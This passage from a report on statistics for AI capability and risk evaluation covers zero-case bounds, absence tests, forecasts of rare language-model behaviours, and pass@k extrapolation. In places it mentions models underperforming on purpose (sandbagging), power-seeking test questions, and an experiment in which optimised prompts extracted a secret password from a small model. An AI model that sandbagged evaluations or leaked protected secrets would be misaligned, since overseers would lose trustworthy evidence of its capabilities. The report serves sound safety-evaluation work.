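The simplest reward gave the best average and tied for the best lower tail, but its worst episodes were considerably worse than those under the standard penalties. Bates and colleagues conclude that such simple rewards lower risk. That held on average in their other simulator, but these results are evidence against it as a general rule.

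On the largest network, with 50 machines, 23 of 25 training runs with the simplest reward produced a perfect defender when the defender moved first. The average across the 25 runs was 1.36 compromised machines, so the other two must have averaged about 17. The interquartile range of the 25 scores is zero, so it doesn't show those two runs. Bates and colleagues applied the tail average to evaluation episodes and the interquartile range to training runs, and their count of perfect runs revealed the split.

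### The limit after zero cases

All of these measures require at least one extreme run, but often an evaluator tests a model repeatedly and never sees the capability. The observed rate is then zero, although the true rate may be higher.

If each run independently has a probability $p$ of showing the capability, the chance that $n$ runs all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

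$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs with no case | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, the limit is close to $3/n$, which doctors call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the seminal discussion of why zero observed events do not mean zero risk. A lower confidence level requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which proposes a way to certify reinforcement-learning agents, reports that about 45 clean episodes give a 5% limit with 90% confidence.

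The limit does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. It means that if the true rate were at the limit or above, a clean result would have happened at most 5% of the time. (The 31% limit given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, which never completed AISI's simulated attack in ten attempts, is higher than 26% because it comes from a two-sided interval.)

Even with a 1% limit per attempt, the overall risk may be high when a user can keep trying. After $n$ clean attempts, the upper limit on the chance of at least one success in $k$ further attempts is $1 - 0.05^{k/n}$. When $k$ equals $n$, this limit is always 95%, so 299 clean tests are compatible with a 95% chance of at least one success in another 299 attempts. To lower the limit to 5%, the evaluator would need about 58 clean tests for every attempt the user can make. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that a clean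 result limits the risk from a whole campaign only when combined with a model of the consequences of failures, such as lost progress.

### Separate limits for models and attempts

The formula applies to training runs as well as to attempts. If a developer trains one model and tests it 299 times without a success, the limit on that model's success rate is 1%. But the limit on the share of training runs that would produce a capable model is still 95%, because the developer has done only one training run.

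If the developer trains ten models and tests each 30 times without seeing the capability, the result also cannot be treated as 300 clean runs. Even if the tests detected the capability perfectly, ten models would only limit the share of capable models to about 26%. With only 30 attempts per model, the tests could also miss a model that succeeds up to about 10% of the time.

Suppose the developer wants to show that fewer than 5% of training runs produce a model with a success rate of 1% or more. If tests never missed such a model, 59 models with no successes in testing would be enough. But a test of 299 attempts per model has about a 5% chance of missing a model with a 1% success rate, which raises the requirement to 62 models and 18,538 attempts in total.

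None of the fifty PolyPythias training runs produced an unusually high scorer. If all five model sizes have the same rate of exceptional runs, this result puts an upper limit of 5.8% on that rate. If the rate depends on size, each size has only ten runs and the limit is 26%, so the best available evidence of this kind for language models is compatible with one run in four producing an exceptional model.

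### Testing a claim that a capability is absent

Developers and regulators increasingly want to know whether a model lacks a dangerous capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator first chooses a threshold $p_0$ for the success rate. The null hypothesis is that the model is at or above the threshold, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that the capability is absent. After $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, the evaluator can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if

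$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_0^{\,j}(1-p_0)^{n-j} \leq 0.05.$$

With no successes, this reduces to $(1-p_0)^n \leq 0.05$, which is the zero-case bound again. "Absent" in this test means rarer than the threshold, because no finite number of attempts can establish a rate of exactly zero.

A test also needs a good chance of passing a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. The table gives the number of attempts required for a threshold of 1%, for each number of successes the evaluator agrees in advance to tolerate. The last two columns show how often a model with a lower true rate would pass.

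| Successes tolerated | Attempts needed | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) also gives the 22% figure, for any event with a true rate of 0.5% and a tolerance of 1%. To clear such a model about 80% of the time, an evaluator would need roughly 2,000 attempts and would have to accept up to 12 successes. Most developers would find it hard to announce that a capability was absent after seeing it 12 times, although the claim would be statistically sound.

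Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited claims of absence relied on evaluations with too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

They also propose stopping early when the evidence is already clear, which can reduce the average number of attempts by up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. Their method is based on the sequential probability ratio test, whose standard formula appears in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026). The evaluator compares the threshold $p_0$ with a lower rate $p_1$ and updates a running total after every attempt. If $S_n$ of the first $n$ attempts succeeded, the total is

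$$L_n = S_n\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n-S_n)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

With $p_0$ at 1% and $p_1$ at 0.1%, each failure adds about 0.009 to the total and each success subtracts 2.3, so one success cancels about 254 failures. For a 5% risk of wrongly declaring absence and an 80% chance of correctly declaring it, the evaluator stops and declares absence when the total reaches 2.77. That takes 307 attempts if none succeeds, about a third fewer than the 473 needed for a fixed test that tolerates one success. If a success occurs within the first 83 attempts, the evaluator stops and declares presence.

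The saving depends on $p_1$. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a 2025 paper on driver-assistance systems, calls one way of setting this alternative arbitrary, although it greatly affects how much testing is needed. If $p_1$ is 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the same test needs 551 clean attempts.

Testing for several capabilities further increases the number of clean attempts needed, because each test is another chance to wrongly conclude that a capability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend correcting for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities and a threshold of 1%, it raises the number of clean attempts needed for each capability from 299 to 528.

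### Whether the attempts were good enough

These sample sizes assume independent attempts with the same chance of success. They also apply only to one computing budget and one way of prompting and equipping the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, since real-world use may bring out more.

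Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much one clean result should change somebody's mind. The subject is harmful outputs, but the calculation is the same for capabilities. If the two possibilities are success rates of $p_1$ and $p_0$, a clean result in $n$ attempts multiplies the odds in favour of $p_1$ by

$$\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

If the event never occurs in 520 attempts, the odds that its rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. The test therefore gives strong evidence about fairly common events but almost none about rare ones.

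Kaur's more useful result is that one strong attempt can replace thousands of weak ones. Suppose a skilled team would get the harmful result 90% of the time if the risk is high and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. If that team tries once and fails, this is as much evidence of acceptable risk as about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful result, where the corresponding rates per prompt are 0.1% and 0.05%. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and they would be hard to establish for a real team. Even so, an evaluator with a fixed budget should probably spend some of it on stronger attempts before adding more repetitions.

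In practice, claims that a capability is absent rest on more than counts. AISI's template for arguing that a system is not capable enough to be dangerous combines test results with reasons to believe that the testers got the model's best performance and that it did not underperform on purpose. AISI considers this a good argument for systems of low capability but thinks that confidence in it should fall as results approach the danger threshold. The statistics support this, since a true rate just below the threshold takes the most attempts to distinguish from one above it.

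A claim that something is absent can also be correct but inadequately supported. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. But METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. It agreed partly because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

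### From tested tasks to untested ones

So far, all the attempts have been at one task or at tasks drawn at random from the population of interest. A claim such as "this model cannot write working malware" covers many tasks that nobody has tested. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) examines when a finite test can support such a broad claim.

Their positive result concerns average performance across several environments, such as different kinds of computer network. If the $m$ environments have nothing in common, the evaluator has to test each one separately, and the number of tests grows in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. If they overlap, one pool of tests can serve them all. The evaluator draws tasks from the pool and gives more weight to those that are more common in the environment of interest.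 The number of tests sufficient for a probability of error no greater than $\delta$ then grows as

$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the χ²-radius, which measures how badly the best possible pool matches the environment it suits least. If all the environments are identical, $V$ is 0. If ten environments share no tasks, $V$ is 9, and the evaluator needs about ten times as many tests as for identical ones. The method requires the evaluator to know how common each task is in each environment, which is hard to know for real-world cyberattacks.

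The negative result concerns claims about every possible input. Wu and colleagues compare a model that never produces a certain result with one that produces it only on a small hidden block of inputs. The two look identical unless a test input falls in the block. For example, if inputs are 30 binary digits long, giving about 1.07 billion possible inputs, and the block contains 1,001 of them, they argue that even 268,000 tests cannot reliably distinguish the two models, however the evaluator chooses them.

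This is consistent with the zero-case bound. If those 268,000 tests were random and none produced the result, the upper limit on the share of inputs that do would be about 1 in 90,000. A typical input would then be very unlikely to produce the result, but 12,000 inputs could still do so. Those inputs matter because people who want to misuse a model search for them.

Wu and colleagues prove the result for simple logical circuits and expect a similar one for neural networks. The result does not hold when the evaluator knows enough about how the model works. For example, in one family of functions they describe, any function that makes errors is wrong on half of all inputs, so a few random tests would reveal the problem. Nobody has shown that dangerous capabilities in language models have this kind of structure.

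### Repeated attempts that resemble one another

Attempts that share a prompt or a starting environment count for less than independent ones. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is now the number of attempts in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts in the same group. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 attempts without a success, 30 with each of ten prompts.

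| Correlation within a prompt | Effective attempts | Approximate 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

By the same reasoning, the 400 results in Milletarì and Kundu's simulated example estimate average performance across tasks only about as precisely as 47 independent results would.

Evaluators normally estimate $\rho$ by checking whether successes cluster within groups, but they can't do this when all 300 attempts fail. They have to take the correlation from other tasks or assume a value, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. It is safer to vary the prompts and starting conditions so that fewer attempts share them. With one attempt at each of 300 independently chosen prompts, the 1% limit would apply to the average success rate across prompts of that kind.

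Training runs can be correlated too. Ten fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model count as a single run when the question is about rare accidents in pretraining.

### What large ensembles cost

One objection is that this many runs would be too expensive. Bates and colleagues used about 1,478 processor-days, including preliminary experiments and reruns, to train and test small agents on simulated networks. For a frontier language model, a full training run is the most expensive step in development, and 59 of them would cost 59 times as much and still leave a limit of 5%.

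The objection is much weaker for evaluation runs. AISI and Irregular reported an average cost of about $10 per attempt at a short cyber task, so 299 attempts would cost roughly $3,000. Long tasks can cost far more. Kapoor and colleagues spent $1,000 on their App Store trial, and 299 trials at that price would cost about $300,000. Sampling in stages can help. *CORE-RL* recommends starting with a small batch and adding more only while certification still looks feasible, because the number of episodes needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the threshold.

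For training runs, the first few repetitions reduce the limit the most. A second clean run lowers it from 95% to 78%, and ten bring it to 26%. After that, halving the limit takes about twice as many runs. A developer who can afford ten runs of a smaller model could therefore rule out exceptional runs being common at that size if all ten were clean, but could not rule out one run in ten being exceptional. To say anything about rarer runs, the developer would have to assume something about the shape of the tail or about how results at one size carry over to another.

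## Whether unseen extremes can be forecast

The zero-case limit treats all failures alike. After 299 failed attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is 1%, whether the model often came close or never did. Extreme value forecasting uses the near misses. Hydrologists use a much shorter record to estimate how high a once-in-500-years flood would be, based on how quickly the largest recorded floods become rarer with size. Evaluators can apply the same idea to AI models.

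*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known method for forecasting rare behaviours in language models. A test set usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model answers billions a day, so a behaviour can be absent from the test and still occur regularly in use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviours occur on realistic prompts but loses resolution when they are rare enough.

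Jones and colleagues studied harmful answers and actions, so their results concern propensity and safeguards rather than capability. But their method needs only a probability for each query, so the calculation would be the same for the probability of solving a hard task.

### From near misses to a forecast

The method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. If a model complies with a query once in 10,000 tries, the query would almost certainly look safe in a single test, although it is riskier than one the model always refuses.

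An evaluator can estimate the probability that a model gives a particular answer by sampling many responses and counting how often that answer appears. The evaluator can instead calculate the probability of one exact wording of the answer by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token in it. This takes a single pass through the model and can measure probabilities of one in a million or less, but it leaves out every other wording with the same meaning.

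Jones and colleagues then convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. They assume that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a<0.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest score counts as the 1-in-1,000 level, the second-highest as 2 in 1,000, and so on down to 10 in 1,000. To forecast the 1-in-$n$ level for a larger $n$, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score, then convert it back to a probability:

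$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

A straight line in these units means that $-\log p$ shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$ for the 1-in-100 query and $10^{-4}$ for the 1-in-1,000 query. In base 10, $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast is that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase.

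| Level | $-\log_{10} p$ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The example also shows why the score has two logarithms. Extending $\log p$ itself in a straight line would give a probability of 100% at 1 in 100,000 and more than 100% after that, which is impossible.

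Small errors in the measured values grow the further the line is extended. If the 1-in-1,000 query had a probability of 0.003% instead of 0.01%, roughly a threefold difference, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%, a nearly sixfold difference.

The straight line is based on a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three distributions. The Gumbel distribution arises from tails that thin out roughly exponentially, the Fréchet from heavier tails, and the reverse Weibull from tails with an upper limit. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel case, partly by analogy with training, in which a model's loss falls by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in computing power. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the evidence for it is the forecasts' accuracy.

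### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for harmful technical information. Jones and colleagues gave these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They fitted the line to sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecast with the actual value. Their baseline was a log-normal fit, which uses the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, while the line is fitted to only the ten highest.

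They report errors on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten. The table also covers two other quantities they forecast from the same line.

| Forecast quantity | Average log error, line through top ten | Average log error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
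| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average log error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is about 250. The line also underestimated the highest probability in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. For a decision about releasing a model, underestimating this probability is usually worse than overestimating it.

Although the average error was a factor of 50, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The remaining 28% must therefore have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer with a single test set would not know whether its forecast was one of the useful majority or the badly wrong minority. With larger test sets, the average log error fell from 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit hardly improved.

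The last row of the table matters because the overall risk can be high even when the risk from each query is tiny. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Most of these probabilities were for a single wording of the harmful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average log error was 0.17, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The probabilities in this experiment were much larger, which leaves less room for errors of many orders of magnitude.

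The advantage over the log-normal fit was smaller in tests of power-seeking and similar choices. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the instructions that give a model its role. The line's average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the log-normal fit. The errors rose to 14 points for the line and 18 for the log-normal fit on the questions for which a developer would need a forecast, those where no system prompt in the sample had made the undesired answer more likely than not.

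The forecasts also helped somewhat in choosing how to search for failures. The researchers used them to decide whether, on a fixed budget, a cheap or a more expensive model should write the test queries. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

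*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports a reliable forecast of worst-case risk on unseen queries, but its test was much easier. The test used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%, so the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the sample. The queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both sets.

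Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their data, because checking a longer forecast would require generating millions or billions of queries. They expect the trend to continue beyond that range. They also drew the later queries from the same source as the test queries, whereas real users change their queries once they see how a model responds. They point out that forecasting from queries received during deployment would reduce both problems, because the sample would keep growing and come from actual users.

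### Why a straight line tends to overestimate

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, work out where the errors of this method come from. For a forecast of the highest score in a larger set, they show that

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} = T + C - G + \text{remainder},$$

where $T$ is the rank term, $C$ the curvature term and $G$ the occupancy term.

The rank term comes from fitting a line to a few noisy points. Even if the true tail is straight, the ten highest scores in a sample depend partly on chance. Least squares then tends to make the line too flat, so it reaches the 1-in-$n$ level at too high a score. The size of this bias depends on how many points the evaluator fits and how far the line extends, and the model affects it only by setting the scale.

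The table gives the average bias for ten points. One unit is how much the 1-in-$n$ score rises when $n$ grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72).

| Size of the larger set relative to the sample | True rise in the 1-in-$n$ score | Average overestimate of that score | Average overestimate of the actual highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

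Each further tenfold extension adds about 0.7 to the overestimate, so the forecast rises about a third too fast. In the worked example, if the true values followed the table exactly, the average forecast score for the 1-in-100,000 query would correspond to a probability of about 6% instead of 1.7%. Schwarzer and Niekum ran the method a million times on artificial data with a straight tail, and the average errors matched their formula closely.

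This bias helps to explain the 34% figure. The highest of $n$ scores exceeds the 1-in-$n$ level about 63% of the time, so a forecaster who knew that level exactly would underestimate the actual maximum that often. The line underestimated it about half as often, which is consistent with a tendency to overestimate the level. A developer who wants to avoid false reassurance may accept this bias, although it also means more false alarms.

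Real tails are often curved. A straight-line forecast is too high if each tenfold increase in queries adds less to the top score than the one before, and too low if each adds more. This error, called the curvature term, depends on both the model and the score, so correcting for it requires knowing the shape of the tail beyond the sample.

Schwarzer and Niekum examined how much shapes differ in practice by scoring real chatbot conversations in several ways, including the length and toxicity of the replies. They fitted lines to samples of 5,000 and forecast the highest score among 50,000. In the units of the table above, the average error ranged from an underestimate of 0.7 to an overestimate of 2.5. The rank term alone would have given an overestimate of 0.8 every time.

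They attribute some of the large overestimates to scores with an upper limit, because the fitted line keeps rising after the real scores level off. Many capability scores have such a limit. For example, a line fitted to the number of steps completed in AISI's 32-step simulated attack could easily forecast 40 completed steps.

### When the sample misses a rare cluster

The occupancy term is the most dangerous one, because it makes the forecast too low. It arises when a small group of queries carries much higher risk than the rest and none of them happens to be in the sample. The scores then form the same kind of two-cluster mixture as training runs that either learn a skill or don't. If the rare cluster makes up a share $\epsilon$ of all queries, the chance that a sample of $m$ misses it and a larger set of $N$ contains it is

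$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right].$$

Suppose one query in 10,000 has an unusual form that gets past a model's safeguards. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. If the sample contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them describes only how the risk of ordinary queries grows. Fitting more of the sample's scores or using a more flexible curve doesn't help, since the sample has no information about the unusual queries.

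Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation deliberately. They gave a small Qwen model a secret password, instructed it never to reveal the password, and then tried to extract it with a mixture of moderately effective prompts and a few optimised by a search algorithm. The optimised prompts were so rare that the sample usually contained none. In one illustrative case, the line predicted that the worst prompt would extract the password about 35% of the time, but it actually did so about 93% of the time.

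As a remedy, they propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts into a sample and a larger set, calculate the forecast error, and adjust the model's weights to reduce it. A simple version of this often made the model predictable by making it worse, because raising the risk of many prompts can straighten the tail. They therefore blocked adjustments that would increase the risk on any prompt.

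With that safeguard, the squared forecast error for the worst prompt fell about 60-fold on new passwords, compared with less than 20-fold for ordinary training against leaks. The gain was only 1.4-fold on a model with 8 billion parameters, whose forecasts were better to begin with. In a second test, where a small agent had to avoid traps on a grid, ordinary training reduced the error about as much as the new method. The training pools also included the rare prompts and trap layouts, so these results don't show that the method can prepare a model for a cluster nobody has discovered.

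### Forecasting pass@k beyond the attempts made

Extrapolating over attempts bears more directly on capability. An evaluator who has tried each problem 16 times may want to know what share of the problems the model would solve at least once in 1,000 attempts. The usual estimate of pass@k works only for k up to the number of attempts made, so going further requires an assumption about how success rates vary from problem to problem.

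The simplest assumption is a power law. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran models up to 10,000 times on each problem and fitted power laws to the results. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues offered an explanation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). If the share of problems with a success rate below $x$ is about $Cx^\alpha$ for small $x$, then the share still unsolved after $k$ attempts is roughly proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the number of unsolved problems.

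Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise some of the common ways of fitting such curves. One of these sorts problems into bins by their observed success rates and fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the number in each bin. They prefer the Beta–Binomial method, which fits a beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem, and they spend extra attempts on the hard problems. Once the two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the distribution are known, the forecast follows:

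$$1-\text{pass@}k = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show how much of any forecast of unseen extremes comes from its assumptions. Suppose an evaluator makes $n$ attempts at each problem and counts how many problems have 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $n$ successes. If $p$ is a problem's success rate, the expected share of problems with $c$ successes is the average of $\binom{n}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-c}$ over all problems. Expanding this expression gives no power of $p$ higher than $p^n$. The counts therefore determine only the first $n$ moments of the success rates, which are the averages of $p, p^2, \ldots, p^n$.

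The share of problems unsolved after $k$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is a problem's chance of being solved on one attempt. Expanding this expression gives powers of $p$ up to $p^k$, so the average depends on the first $k$ moments of $p$. With only $n$ attempts per problem, the data can't be used to estimate moments beyond the $n$th, which are needed when $k$ is larger than $n$. Adding more problems makes the estimates of the first $n$ moments more precise but doesn't make it possible to estimate higher ones.

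A small invented example with two attempts per problem shows what can go wrong. The two benchmarks below have the same first two moments.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 10% on half the problems, 30% on the other half | 0% on a fifth of the problems, 25% on the rest |
| No success in two attempts | 65% | 65% |
| One success | 30% | 30% |
| Two successes | 5% | 5% |
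| pass@10 | 81% | 75% |
| pass@100 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

An evaluator who ran the model twice on each of a million problems from each benchmark would see identical results, even though the model, with enough attempts, can solve every problem in Benchmark A but only four fifths of those in Benchmark B.

Singh and Singh also calculated how wide the range of possible answers is on real benchmarks, including MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and CodeContests (programming puzzles). They used the public results from Brown and colleagues, with 10,000 attempts per problem, and worked out what a test with only 16 or 64 attempts would have shown. The ranges cover every distribution of success rates that would give the same counts.

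| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts, from the full data | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

Sixteen attempts per problem on MATH are too few to separate difficult problems from nearly impossible ones. A model will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time on a problem with a 1% success rate, and almost always on one with a 0.01% rate. After 1,000 attempts, it would almost certainly have solved the 1% problem but would still have a 90% chance of having failed every attempt at the 0.01% problem.

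With 64 attempts the ranges become very narrow, but they assume that the evaluator knows the exact distribution of success counts, as if there were infinitely many problems. With about 130 problems, chance makes that distribution uncertain. Singh and Singh give a cruder interval with guaranteed coverage for a finite test, based only on how many problems had no success. For the smaller MATH model and 16 attempts, this interval typically ran from practically zero to 42%.

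The Beta–Binomial method gives a single figure instead of the range, and that figure can be badly wrong. Fitted to 64 attempts, it forecast that the smaller model would leave 8.7% of MATH problems unsolved and the larger one 4.3%. Singh and Singh's best estimates on the same basis were 6.6% and 3.0%, so the method somewhat underestimated what the models could do. On GSM8K it forecast 0.001% unsolved, but the best estimate was 0.21%.

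One hard problem caused the GSM8K error. The model solved it 13 times in 10,000 attempts and solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth beta curve fitted to the easy problems assigns almost no probability to an isolated difficult one. This resembles the missing-cluster error of Schwarzer and Niekum, except that here the unusual problem was in the data but the assumed curve did not capture it.

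The theorem applies to the pooled counts from problems drawn at random. If the evaluator uses a fixed benchmark and keeps separate results for each problem, the data can in principle determine each problem's success rate. But with 16 attempts per problem the estimate is very rough, since a problem with no successes could have a true rate as high as 17%.

Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators report direct estimates, the range that the data allow and any model-based forecast as separate figures. They don't reject power laws or the Beta–Binomial method. Separate reporting seems right for claims about dangerous capabilities, where a power law that predicted well on held-out attempts may still provide little information about the hardest tasks.

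Jones and colleagues' method avoids this limit only when an evaluator can read a success probability directly from the model's token probabilities. This is possible for a fixed sentence but not for a cyberattack, which can succeed in many ways and depends on how other computers respond. An evaluator would instead have to count successes over repeated attempts, and fitting the line requires ten queries that each succeed at least once. Even for short answers, Jones and colleagues had to raise the number of samples from 100 to 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced the behaviour.

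### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

Forecasting from near misses fails when the sample contains none, so some researchers try to estimate very small probabilities directly. Importance sampling changes the sampling so that the rare event happens more often, then gives each occurrence less weight to compensate. If $f(x)$ is the ordinary probability of an input or output $x$ and $g(x)$ its probability under the altered sampling, the estimate is the average of

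$$\mathbf{1}[x \text{ shows the event}]\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}$$

over samples drawn from $g$. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance. Ten thousand ordinary samples would contain no case 99% of the time. If the altered sampling raises the chance to 1 in 100, the same number of samples would contain about 100 cases, each with an average weight of 1/10,000, and the estimate would again come to about one in a million.

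*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers practical tools of this general kind for generating rare outputs and estimating their probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using precise estimates for individual queries as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. This would reduce the error in each of the ten points but not reveal a cluster the sample had missed. Schwarzer and Niekum note a related weakness in importance sampling, which is that the altered sampling must cover every region where failures occur, and finding those regions is usually the original problem.

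The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes studying a network's internal computation to estimate how likely it is to produce a certain output, even if nobody has found an input that does so. Suppose a detector flags an output only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a flag is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling.

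However, independence is a strong assumption. If a single cause switches on all 20 features together, the true probability is 1%, and the estimate is too low by 38 orders of magnitude. Most of the difficulty is in finding such connections.

The Center describes a method that works through the network one layer at a time. It starts with a distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of activations in the first layer, for example with a normal distribution that has the right means and correlations. It uses this to approximate the distribution for the next layer, and so on up to the detector's output. In principle, the calculation can include inputs too rare to appear in any sample.

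The Center itself considers this version fundamentally flawed because each step discards information about how the network produced its values. For example, one layer might calculate a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next might calculate it again and check that the two answers agree. They always agree, but an approximation that treats them as independent coin flips puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

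*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the Center's experiments on small transformers, which compared importance sampling with a version of this approach that fits a distribution to the network's final outputs and extends it into the tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods were better than drawing random samples.

Computing exact answers is intractable in general, even for simple logical formulas. The Center hopes for estimates good enough to reveal a model that would deliberately cause harm under some conditions. To estimate capability, an evaluator would also need a way to detect success from the model's output alone. That may be feasible for a mathematical proof, but whether a long attack on a network succeeds depends on how the network responds, so the calculation would have to include those responses.

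### Extending forecasts to training runs

These methods all start from one trained model and extrapolate to more queries, attempts or inputs. Forecasting an exceptional *training run* would mean scoring models trained with the same recipe, instead of queries, and extrapolating from the upper tail of those scores to runs that nobody has carried out.

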